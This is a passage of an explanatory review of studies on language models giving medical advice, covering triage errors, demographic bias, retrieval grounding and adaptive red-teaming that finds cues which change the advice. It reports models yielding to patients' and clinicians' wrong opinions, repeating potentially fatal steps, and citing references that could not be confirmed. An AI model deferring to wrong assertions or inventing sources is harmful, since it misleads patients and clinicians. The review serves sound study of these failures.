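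The test found no significant effect of race, gender or obstacles to care, but for race this is weak evidence of fairness. Among clear cases that needed care within two days, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 19 of 112 answers for Black patients and 16 of 112 for the others. The odds ratio was 1.96, with a confidence interval of 0.51 to 7.53, so a large bias against Black patients remains possible, as the team acknowledged in its reply to reviewers. The prompts also never described anyone as White, so the test compared Black patients with patients of unstated race. Earlier work had found demographic bias in general-purpose models.

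### The crisis banner and stated confidence

When a user appears to be at risk of suicide, ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a link to a crisis line. The team tested this with seven scenarios, each with and without test results, and 16 variants of each version. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 answers. For one patient who had thought of a specific method, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms, and in none when the message also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

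Mount Sinai described the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk" because the banner appeared more reliably for some patients with no method in mind than for patients who had one. The counts support "erratic" better than "inverted". The banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers for patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method, 23 of 96 for those with active thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 for a patient with only passive thoughts. A single scenario accounts for each total. Whatever the pattern, it is a serious fault that blood tests can stop the banner from appearing.

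When a reviewer asked whether the model's stated confidence gave any warning of a mistake, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that it averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. Most of this gap came from differences between vignettes, since the model was a little more confident on easier cases. Among answers to the same vignette, higher confidence did not predict a correct answer, though the interval around that result was wide. In any case, a patient could hardly use a three-point difference.

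### Whether the answer format caused the errors

OpenAI told Pulse, a British news outlet for family doctors, that the test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The test required a single-letter answer and barred the model from asking questions, but people at home don't set such limits. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at Macquarie University in Australia examined how much that format mattered. They tested several leading models directly, not through ChatGPT Health.

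They began with an asthma case of their own and asked each model about it 25 times in each format. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | Had to choose one letter | Answered in its own words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 (16%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 (24%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 (0%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |
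| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |

For three of the five models, having to choose a letter seemed to explain the whole failure. But this result did not hold with the Mount Sinai team's original symptoms-only prompts, which also required a letter. With those prompts, GPT-5.2 sent the patient to the emergency department in all 16 variants of the asthma case and all 16 of the ketoacidosis case. Claude Opus 4.6, which the letter format had not affected, did so in only 7 of the asthma variants and 9 of the ketoacidosis variants. Opus recognised ketoacidosis as an emergency in all eight variants without a relative's reassuring remark, but in only one of the eight with it. This anchoring effect was much stronger than the one the Mount Sinai team saw in ChatGPT Health, and it occurred in a clear emergency.

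In October 2026 the Macquarie group added a fuller replication, with all 60 original vignettes, six models and four formats. This time free text did slightly worse overall than the original prompt, with 78.7% of answers correct compared with 81.8%. Rewriting the vignettes as ordinary patient messages but still requiring a letter as the answer did best, at 84.4%. On the four emergency vignettes that produced the 52% figure, the under-triage rate was 17% with the original prompt, 50% with free text, and 21% with patient-style messages that required a letter answer.

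The 50% is less serious than it looks, because every one of those supposed misses told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no level between C (24 to 48 hours) and D (now), and the judges, which were language models too, scored the advice as C. Many free-text answers also included conditional advice, such as going straight to hospital if a home test showed a certain result. A doctor who audited a small sample of 23 responses rated 20 as safe. The doctor's own choice of level fell outside the accepted range for more than half of the disputed answers, so some of the "errors" are disagreements between doctors.

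An earlier version of the paper attributed the errors to the test format, not the models' capability. The October version says "not only" capability, and the evidence supports only this weaker claim. The replication also can't rule out a capability problem in ChatGPT Health, which ran on a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, according to the original study's log. Neither team let the models ask a question and receive an answer, as a triage nurse would. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call a test with scripted patient replies the most important missing experiment in this field.

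### The same cases in OpenEvidence

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, put the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a medical search engine for doctors that looks up sources before answering. It under-triaged the patient in 12.5% of its answers to emergency prompts, compared with 52% for ChatGPT Health, and the reassuring remarks had no detectable effect. It missed no emergencies when the prompt included test results, but missed 25% when given symptoms alone. It was no better than ChatGPT Health at recognising patients who could stay at home, and over-triaged 68% of them.

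In 65 of its 960 answers, OpenEvidence declined to assign a level and asked for more evidence, which ChatGPT Health never did. All 65 were responses to symptoms-only prompts about minor or routine problems, so declining delayed nobody with an emergency. Among clear cases where it did choose a level, OpenEvidence was right 71.3% of the time. If refusals count as failures to answer correctly, the figure falls to about 67%, almost the same as ChatGPT Health's 66%. The two systems differed mainly in the direction of their errors, and OpenEvidence's are preferable because missed emergencies are worse than needless trips. However, its 12.5% comes from the same two patients, so the effective sample is again small.

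### Real emergency department records

*Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) used hospital records instead of a handful of invented patients. The records covered all 16,107 adults who walked into a German university emergency department over about five months. The 16 models assigned Emergency Severity Index levels using the information that nurses had recorded at triage, such as the main complaint and vital signs, and the researchers compared these levels with the ones the nurses had assigned.

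They measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. The results ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, and most models did moderately well at best. Only one set-up, which led the model through the triage decision step by step, came close to the agreement reported between human triage staff.

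The models were also overconfident. The average gap between their stated confidence and their actual agreement with the nurses ranged from about 10 to 36 percentage points. In 23% of the cases that were run repeatedly, the output varied substantially, so a patient's priority could depend on which run the hospital used.

Nedos and colleagues found even less agreement in a Thessaloniki study that compared models' triage levels with those assigned by emergency physicians. The best of seven models had a kappa of 0.467 and matched the physician's exact level 61.7% of the time. GPT-5 Instant, a fast version of OpenAI's model at the time, had a kappa of only 0.176.

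Nurses and doctors sometimes assign the wrong triage level, although they can see a patient's colour and breathing, which records capture poorly. When a model disagrees with them, the model will sometimes be right. Researchers can't identify those cases from measures of agreement, so they would need to follow the patients and see who deteriorated.

### Treatment advice and severe harm

Besides how soon a patient needs care, medical advice covers tests, drugs, referrals and follow-up. The most detailed measurement of harm from advice on these comes from a benchmark built on written consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor describes a patient and asks a specialist what to do. The researchers rewrote 100 of these cases so that nobody could identify the patients, then made ten variants of each with changes that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.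 As in the ChatGPT Health test, the variants are not independent cases, but here the researchers allowed for that in their margins of error.

For each case, the researchers listed good and bad actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in total. Three physicians rated every action on a nine-point scale for how appropriate it was and how much harm could result from taking or omitting it. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed that it was. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had suffered a dangerous reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug. A stronger answer was to stop the next infusion and send her to an allergy specialist, while a weaker one was to go ahead with it more slowly and with extra medication beforehand.

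One study tested 20 language models and four medical tools that search the literature. The medical tools tended to do better. Following the worst-performing system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a reply about anaemia that doesn't mention checking for bleeding.

The 24.6% figure measures potential harm to patients, none of whom were actually harmed, and assumes that a doctor would do everything the model recommended and nothing else. The automated grader also often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might well arrange without a reminder. The alternative to imperfect advice may be no advice at all, and when the researchers scored a response that recommended nothing, it had more potential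 for harm than any of the models' responses.

They also ran a randomised study with 101 US physicians, mostly in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six of the cases: two with ordinary references and no AI, two with a chat assistant running GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored higher for including necessary actions and lower for including inappropriate ones, with severe errors counting 24 times as much as mild ones. Physicians scored higher when assigned the assistant than when assigned ordinary references, but lower than many AI systems working alone.

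Part of the reason is that when physicians used the assistant, they often left out appropriate actions it had suggested. They sent it fewer than two messages on average in these cases. They also thought of appropriate actions that the assistant had missed, and if they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or GPT-5.4 did. However, a score that rewards completeness favours long lists, and the study did not test whether patients would do better on the longer plans.

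## How patient identity, wording and suggestion bias the advice

The ChatGPT Health test varied a patient's race, gender and obstacles to care, as well as a relative's remark, while keeping the symptoms the same. In a swap test like this, researchers hold the clinical facts fixed, change one attribute and compare the recommendations. They have used swap tests to study how advice changes with the patient's identity, the wording of the message and what somebody has already suggested.

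### How a swap test works

Suppose a researcher invents 100 patients with abdominal pain and writes each case twice, describing the patient first as a corporate lawyer and then as a low-paid cleaner. The researcher asks a model whether the patient in each version needs a CT scan.

| Model's advice | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Scan for both | 40 |
| Scan for neither | 45 |
| Scan for the lawyer only | 12 |
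| Scan for the cleaner only | 3 |

The model recommends a scan for 52 lawyers and 43 cleaners, a gap of 9 percentage points. Only the 15 pairs where the answers differ are evidence of bias. In 12 of them the model recommends a scan only for the lawyer, and in 3 only for the cleaner. Random variation alone would make some pairs differ, but about equally in both directions. It would produce a split at least this uneven only about 3.5% of the time, so this model probably does favour lawyers. The test can't show whether it recommends too many scans for lawyers or too few for cleaners without a reference judgment of who needed one.

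Some differences in advice between patients are correct. A 25-year-old woman with lower abdominal pain may have a pregnancy outside the womb, so a model should suggest a pregnancy test for her and not for a man with the same pain. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* assumes that triage should not depend on sex or race, because the Emergency Severity Index has no rules based on either, but it concedes that sex in particular can matter.

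A reasonable standard is that an attribute should change the advice only if, given everything else in the case, it changes the right treatment or shifts the risk enough to matter. In the earlier example, the threshold for sending a patient to hospital was about 5%, so an attribute that raises the chance of an emergency from 3% to 7% should change the advice, but one that raises it only to 4% should not.

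### Race, sex, income and housing

Early tests were small. *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* put 19 vignettes to ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard in May 2023. For one vignette, a chatbot suggested coronary artery disease for White men, White women and Black men, but not for Black women or for Hispanic patients of either sex. The researchers kept only the first answer to each prompt, so some of these differences may be random.

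Another early concern was false statements about race. *Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which four commercial models repeated discredited claims about racial differences in lung capacity and pain thresholds. Newer models have replaced those four, and much of the later research looks for differences in advice, because a model can give two patients different advice without stating anything false. Wang and colleagues found no stigmatising or harmful language in their own test of seven recent models, but the prompts they scored for language didn't mention race or income, so this doesn't show that recent models no longer repeat the discredited claims.

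A much larger swap test appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave each of 1,000 emergency department cases 32 different patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine models. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further testing more often for low-income ones. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients.

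The absolute difference behind a ratio like that depends on the base rate. If a model recommended the assessment for 2% of other patients, it would recommend it for 12% to 14% of these groups. Homelessness affects health, so some differences might be medically justified. But *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from the University of California, San Francisco, reports that the differences did not match what doctors would recommend. It also reports that changing the prompt reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o.

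*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* examined combinations of sex and race. The researchers wrote 12 versions of each real emergency record, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. After they excluded records with too much missing data, 2,280 versions remained. They asked seven models to assign each version a level on the Emergency Severity Index, where a lower number is more urgent. GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average of 2.38 and White men 3.05. The gap is about two-thirds of a level, though the paper calls it nearly a full level. When the researchers asked the model to reason step by step, the gap between the same two groups shrank to 0.23.

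This pattern runs against the usual disparities in health care, where minority patients tend to wait longer or get less care. The paper's text describes White men as the least favoured group in every model, but its table puts them last in only three of the seven, including one where they tie with Asian men. Two models, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant effect of sex or race. Of the two, only o3-mini reasons before answering, so reasoning may help but can't be the only factor.

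Wang and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and three from Chinese developers. They described two ten-year-olds who differed in one attribute, stated that everything else was equal, and asked which child had the higher risk of obesity. They then asked again after giving both children the same risk factor, such as too little sleep. They collected 1,638 answers using six topics, six comparisons and three repeats, plus some prompts that mentioned no group.

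The models named the low-income child in 40 of 42 decisions. Most also named the Black or Hispanic child over the White one on most topics. The answers about race match the pattern in the United States, where obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children, but a difference between groups need not apply to two children who are alike in every other way. Suppose 30% of poorer children and 10% of richer ones have obesity, whatever their race, and that three-quarters of one racial group but a quarter of another are poor. The groups' rates are then 25% and 15%, yet two children with the same family income have the same risk. The answers about race are therefore hard to defend when the prompt has made everything else equal. Those about income are easier to defend because low income is itself one of the most consistent risk factors.

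The comparison between urban and rural children gave the least stable results. Adding the same risk factor to both children changed the decision 52.4% of the time, compared with 19% for the income comparison. Western models tended to name the rural child and Chinese models the urban one, although every prompt was in English. Either answer can be right, depending on the country, but a parent who asks one chatbot would not learn that.

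### Why the studies disagree

ChatGPT Health showed no significant effect of race, while other models showed large effects. This is partly because models differ, and the same model can show different biases on different tasks. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested transferring uninsured patients more often but rated women's need for pain medication lower, so a test of only one of these outcomes would miss the other bias.

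Results also depend on the comparison group and the prompt. The ChatGPT Health prompts compared Black patients with patients of unstated race, whereas *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* always specified a race. Prompting GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step also changed its results.

Researchers also measure bias in different ways. In the example of the lawyers and cleaners, one team could report that the advice changed in 15% of pairs and another that the gap was 9 points. If the 15 differing pairs had split almost evenly, the first figure would still be 15%, but the second would fall to about 1 point. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found studies using accuracy scores, probability indices and percentages of representation, so their results can't be averaged into one number. Rao, Boutrous and colleagues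 (2026) are conducting a larger review. In *Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models*, they report that a deliberately broad search returned 41,143 records, which they were still screening in September. They call the real-world effectiveness of proposed remedies uncertain.

### Tone and gendered wording

Patients describe the same illness in very different ways. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested whether this changes a model's advice, and compared the models with doctors. They had GPT-4o rewrite patients' Reddit posts, summaries of cancer patients, short primary-care scenarios and dermatology cases. Some rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender, after the researchers had excluded cases with gender-specific medical details. Others made the language more colourful and emotional, or more hesitant and anxious.

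Five models answered three yes-or-no questions about each version: whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician in person, and needed a test or referral. Ten physicians answered the same questions for some of the cases, and none saw two versions of the same case. The majority answer from three physicians on the original wording counted as correct.

On the original wording, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the individual physicians (90.5%). With colourful language, its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points, and that of Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model, fell by about 16. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewording often made this worse.

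A rewrite might accidentally change the medical content, and a different answer could then be right, so the researchers repeated the analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same after the rewrite. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across the four kinds of rewrite.

| Model | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
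| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

The physicians' accuracy hardly changed on these cases, partly because the selection removed every case in which their majority answer changed. The models' losses in accuracy are better evidence, and they were small for some models and serious for others. A model's accuracy on the original wording did not predict how much it lost. MedGemma, which Google developed for medical use, was the least accurate of the five at the start and the steadiest when the wording changed. All five models are old by late 2026, so the size of these losses may differ in current systems.

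### A patient who already has a diagnosis

Many patients already have an explanation for their symptoms in mind when they seek advice. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated this with 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o-mini played the patient. In the neutral condition, it described the case fully and without favouring any answer. In the biased condition, it adopted a plausible wrong answer, stressed the details that fitted it and played down the rest, but left nothing out. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose one of four answers.

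Accuracy fell by 7 to 39 percentage points, and wrong answers disproportionately matched the patient's theory. Each question had three wrong options, so about a third of the errors would have matched the theory if it had no influence. The actual share ranged from 47% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81% for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. Lowering the temperature did not help, and it made the weaker models worse.

The researchers tried three instructions. Telling the model to watch for bias in what the patient said, or to separate facts from opinions step by step, had mixed results. Telling it to consider all relevant medical aspects raised every model's accuracy, but only by 2.5 to 5.5 points. They also tried having a separate reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-mini, read the finished conversation and make the final choice. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

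| Model talking to the patient | Ordinary patient | Biased patient | Biased, told to consider everything | Ordinary, o1-mini decides | Biased, o1-mini decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 85.2 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 81.0 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 54.0 | 78.5 | 67.3 |
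| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 | 29.6 | 78.5 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 39.8 | 78.3 | 65.8 |

Zuo and colleagues calculate that the second model, o1-mini, recovered about 90% to 140% of the lost accuracy, except with GPT-4o. That overstates its resistance to bias, because o1-mini was a better diagnostician and raised scores with ordinary patients too. A fairer measure is the accuracy still lost with the biased patient when o1-mini decides. This loss fell from 39 points to about 15 for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, but rose from 8.5 to 12.4 for GPT-4o. When o1-mini conducted the whole conversation itself, it lost only 2 points, so a more suggestible model may have skewed the conversation before o1-mini read it.

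The simulated patient never wavered and used textbook phrases, which makes this a harsh test. Most real patients hold their theories more loosely.

### A clinician who is wrong

A clinician's opinion often deserves some weight, so an ideal model would adopt good opinions and resist bad ones. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, examined this with 61 published hospital cases and 21 variants of eight models, and ran each case 20 times. The models first worked alone. They then saw the case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and were told to still do their own analysis.

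When the models were given an expert clinician's list of diagnoses, they included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain came from copying, since the expert list contained the answer. When the list lacked the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average, and GPT-4o included it 29.8 points less often. More reasoning shrank this drop in GPT-5, from 10.4 points with no reasoning to between 1.7 and 4.4 at higher settings, but showed no consistent benefit in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

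The mistaken clinician also proposed next steps that could harm the patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal ones in at least one of its 20 runs, and 30% in more than half the runs. Because the models repeated many of these steps only occasionally, the researchers could filter them out by keeping only steps that appeared in most runs. Averaged over all models, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32% to 5%, while keeping 73% of the helpful steps an expert had suggested. The method requires running every question many times.

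In a simpler remedy, researchers added a statement of doubt, beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning", to the clinician's message to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had included the correct diagnosis 75.5% of the time without the clinician's wrong opinion and 65.1% with it, and the added statement eliminated that drop. It also worked for the other two models, and all three still benefited from expert opinions. A clinician who is confidently wrong will not add this statement, but software could add it to every message.

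The remedy did little to restore the correct diagnosis to first place in GPT-5 or Gemini, and it didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the potentially fatal steps.

Lopez and colleagues also had the clinician argue with the model after it had chosen a diagnosis. GPT-4o switched to the correct diagnosis in 100% of the runs where it had been wrong, and to a plausible wrong one in 97% of the runs where it had been right. GPT-5 with reasoning was harder to mislead than GPT-4o but also harder to correct. It switched to a wrong diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, and to a correct one only 26% to 28% of the time. Giving reasons for the wrong diagnosis made GPT-5 without reasoning more likely to accept it, but made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to. Claude accepted the wrong diagnosis in 74% of runs when the clinician simply asserted it and in 43% when the clinician explained it.

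### Searching for the cue that works

All these tests use changes that the researchers fixed in advance. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and in dynamic red-teaming the attack adapts to the system's answers. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 15 models. Its bias test used 415 clinical scenarios, some from an existing dataset and some written by clinicians. After each model answered the original scenario, an attacking model read the scenario and the answer, and chose the change most likely to produce different advice.

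Adding one sentence that invited a mental shortcut, such as an appeal to authority or to a recent memorable case, changed the advice in 81% of tests. Changing the patient's identity, language or emotional tone each changed it in about 24%. These are worst-case rates, because the attacker selected changes for their likely effect. The three lower rates are nearly identical even though the changes were very different, so some of the 24% may be ordinary variation between runs. Such variation is less likely to explain the gap between 24% and 81%, which fits the results of Zuo and of Lopez, where a stated opinion strongly influenced the models.

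### Where the bias comes from

The most common explanation is that models learn associations from their training text and exaggerate them. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 described typical patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common in Black Americans, and made them Black 97% of the time. This shows an exaggerated association but doesn't identify the text that produced it. The split between Western and Chinese models over city and country children also fits the explanation, though those models differ in many ways besides their training text.

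Some of that text records past clinical practice. Rao and colleagues give the example of kidney function, which doctors long estimated with a formula that adjusted for race. US kidney specialists recommended dropping the adjustment in 2021, but decades of papers and notes still contain it. How much this affects current advice is unknown.

Deference to opinions probably comes from a different source, post-training that rewards agreement with the user. Zuo and colleagues and Lopez and colleagues both suggest this cause, but neither team tested it. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* suggests that safety training may have overcorrected and produced the preference for minority patients, but it does not test this either. A direct test would compare the same model before and after each stage of training.

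The experiments tested what changes the size of the effect once a model is in use. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the differences between demographic groups, and stated uncertainty reduced deference to a clinician who was wrong. These results are useful to developers, but they don't show where the bias comes from.

### Whether biased advice changes clinicians' decisions

Biased advice does less damage if clinicians ignore it. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, came closest to testing this. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest pain. They were randomly assigned to see either a White man or a Black woman, who spoke from the same script. They answered four questions about triage, risk and treatment, and could revise each answer after getting advice from GPT-4. For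 two questions the advice was a prepared text, and for the other two they could ask the model anything.

| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

The physicians did change their minds. At first, only 12% gave the right triage answer, full-dose aspirin and the emergency department, and 26% would have had the patient come back in a week. With the model, scores rose by about 18 percentage points for both patients. No group reconsidered its answers without the model, so a second look may account for some of the gain. With 25 physicians per patient, the trial could also have missed a modest difference between the two patients.

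The prepared advice was the same for both patients, and GPT-4's suggestions did not change when the researchers varied the patient's race and gender in their own prompts. The trial therefore tested whether physicians use the same advice equally well for both patients, not how they respond to biased advice. The physicians' willingness to revise their decisions suggests that worse advice for one patient would have led to worse decisions for that patient. Measuring this effect would require a trial that gives some physicians biased advice and others unbiased advice, then compares their decisions.

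## Grounding answers in retrieved medical sources

A model that is unreliable on rare facts may do better if it can look them up. In retrieval grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a chosen set of sources for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt before it answers. OpenEvidence works this way, and so do general chatbots when they search the web.

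### One question, step by step

Suppose a woman writes that she had a baby six days ago, has had a bad headache since this morning and keeps seeing spots. She asks whether it can wait until her appointment next week. It can't, because these may be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure that usually begins in pregnancy but can also start in the weeks after birth.

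The developer first chooses the sources. A current guideline on care after birth would help a model that had learned about pre-eclampsia only as a condition of pregnancy. An outdated leaflet saying that giving birth cures the condition would reinforce the mistake and give the wrong answer a source. A very broad collection brings in irrelevant text. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) combined research abstracts, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia. When someone asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the system retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and a small model used them in its answer. Narrowing the collection did not solve the problem, because accuracy on difficult published cases fell with Wikipedia alone or medical reference works alone.

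Software then splits the documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. This lets the system find one paragraph in a 200-page guideline, but the splitting can separate a recommendation from its conditions. If "arrange a routine review" is in one passage and "for women with normal blood pressure and no symptoms" is in the one before it, the recommendation on its own is dangerous advice.

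Next, the system needs a query. The simplest choice is the patient's own message, but she wrote "seeing spots" where a guideline would have "visual disturbance". Rewriting the message in medical terms can fix this mismatch, but it can also build a wrong guess into the search. In one of Kim and colleagues' cases, a child had ehrlichiosis, an infection spread by ticks. The model's first reasoning favoured parvovirus, so the system searched for that and found nothing on ehrlichiosis.

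The system ranks the passages by how close their embeddings are to the embedding of the query. A common measure treats the two lists of numbers, *q* and *d*, as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| × |*d*|)

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Ranking narrows millions of passages to about a dozen by similarity of subject, which doesn't guarantee that they are useful for the decision. A passage about migraine in healthy adults may closely resemble this woman's message but be about the wrong population.

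The model then selects evidence from the top passages and writes an answer. It can still discard the migraine passage, because the message mentions the birth. It can also overlook the pre-eclampsia passage, or use it but weaken "immediately" to "soon".

Finally, the system attaches citations so that readers can check the answer. A citation can be genuine and still not support its sentence. For example, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used this dose to measure how the body handles the drug. The study did not address whether the dose was safe.

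### How often the steps fail

Kim and colleagues measured these failures one stage at a time. They used 100 questions that patients had sent to an online consultation service and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question came with a list of facts an adequate answer needs, 1,924 in all. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered every question with and without retrieval. Nine medical students compared the retrieved passages and the citations with the lists of needed facts. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged the 800 answers without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval. The two groups made 80,482 judgments in total.

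The search supplied 16 passages per question. Only 21.8% of them supported any must-have fact, even partly, and for 31% of the questions none did. Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the must-have facts, with higher coverage for patients' questions (53.6%) than for exam questions (27.8%). Kim and colleagues point out that a search based on resemblance can miss the evidence needed to tell two diagnoses apart, because that evidence may not resemble the description of the case.

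The models also made poor use of what the search found. GPT-4o cited just under half of the relevant passages it had, and Llama cited 27.4%. Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41.3% were relevant. Both models added references that the search had not returned, which made up 11% of GPT-4o's references and 35% of Llama's. Among the added references that the team checked by hand, it could not confirm the existence of 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's.

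Retrieval made the answers slightly worse on every measure. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with no factual error | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Individual statements that were factual | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every must-have fact | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Must-have facts included | −0.3 | −5.3 |

Most of these changes are small. A six-point change on 200 questions is 12 answers, and the experts agreed only moderately on what was factual. The results are stronger evidence that this kind of retrieval failed to help than that it did much harm.

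The losses in completeness depended on what happened to the evidence. The next table shows the percentage of must-have facts that the answers included without retrieval and with it.

| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7 → 66.8 | 51.9 → 57.1 |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2 → 58.8 | 52.0 → 50.7 |
| Not retrieved | 58.1 → 56.4 | 46.7 → 39.4 |

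The first two rows would differ somewhat anyway, because a model that states a fact is more likely to cite the passage behind it. The last row doesn't have this problem, since it depends only on the search. When the search missed the evidence, Llama left out facts that it had included when given no passages. Llama's statements were also factual less often when they cited an irrelevant passage (85.3%) than when they cited a relevant one (94.0%). For GPT-4o the gap was only two points.

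### Rewriting the query and filtering the passages

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both weaknesses. To improve the search, they had each model answer the question without sources and used that answer as the query. To improve the selection, they trained a small model on the experts' judgments to discard passages with no useful evidence. If no passages remained, the main model answered without them.

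They tested the result on 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks and 1,278 clinical cases from the journal *JAMA*. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval.

| Model | Benchmarks, ordinary retrieval | Benchmarks, improved retrieval | *JAMA* cases, ordinary retrieval | *JAMA* cases, improved retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
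| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Improved retrieval beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models in the study, but the gain over no retrieval was smaller for better models. The two most accurate, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, did best without retrieval. A strong model has probably already learned most of what the textbooks contain, so retrieval adds little and can still mislead it by returning the wrong passages.

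Retrieval can still help strong models by supplying information that pretraining can't, such as a guideline that changed last month, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's records. The benchmarks rarely depend on such information. The pipeline also searched only once per question, while some newer systems search repeatedly and determine when to stop.

Accuracy improved, but the citations were still unreliable. In the *JAMA* cases that experts examined, 36.3% of the passages cited after filtering were irrelevant. Clinicians reviewed 40 real dermatology cases without knowing which method had produced the diagnoses. Each method, including no retrieval, missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six of the 40 cases.

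### Guidelines and past cases in triage

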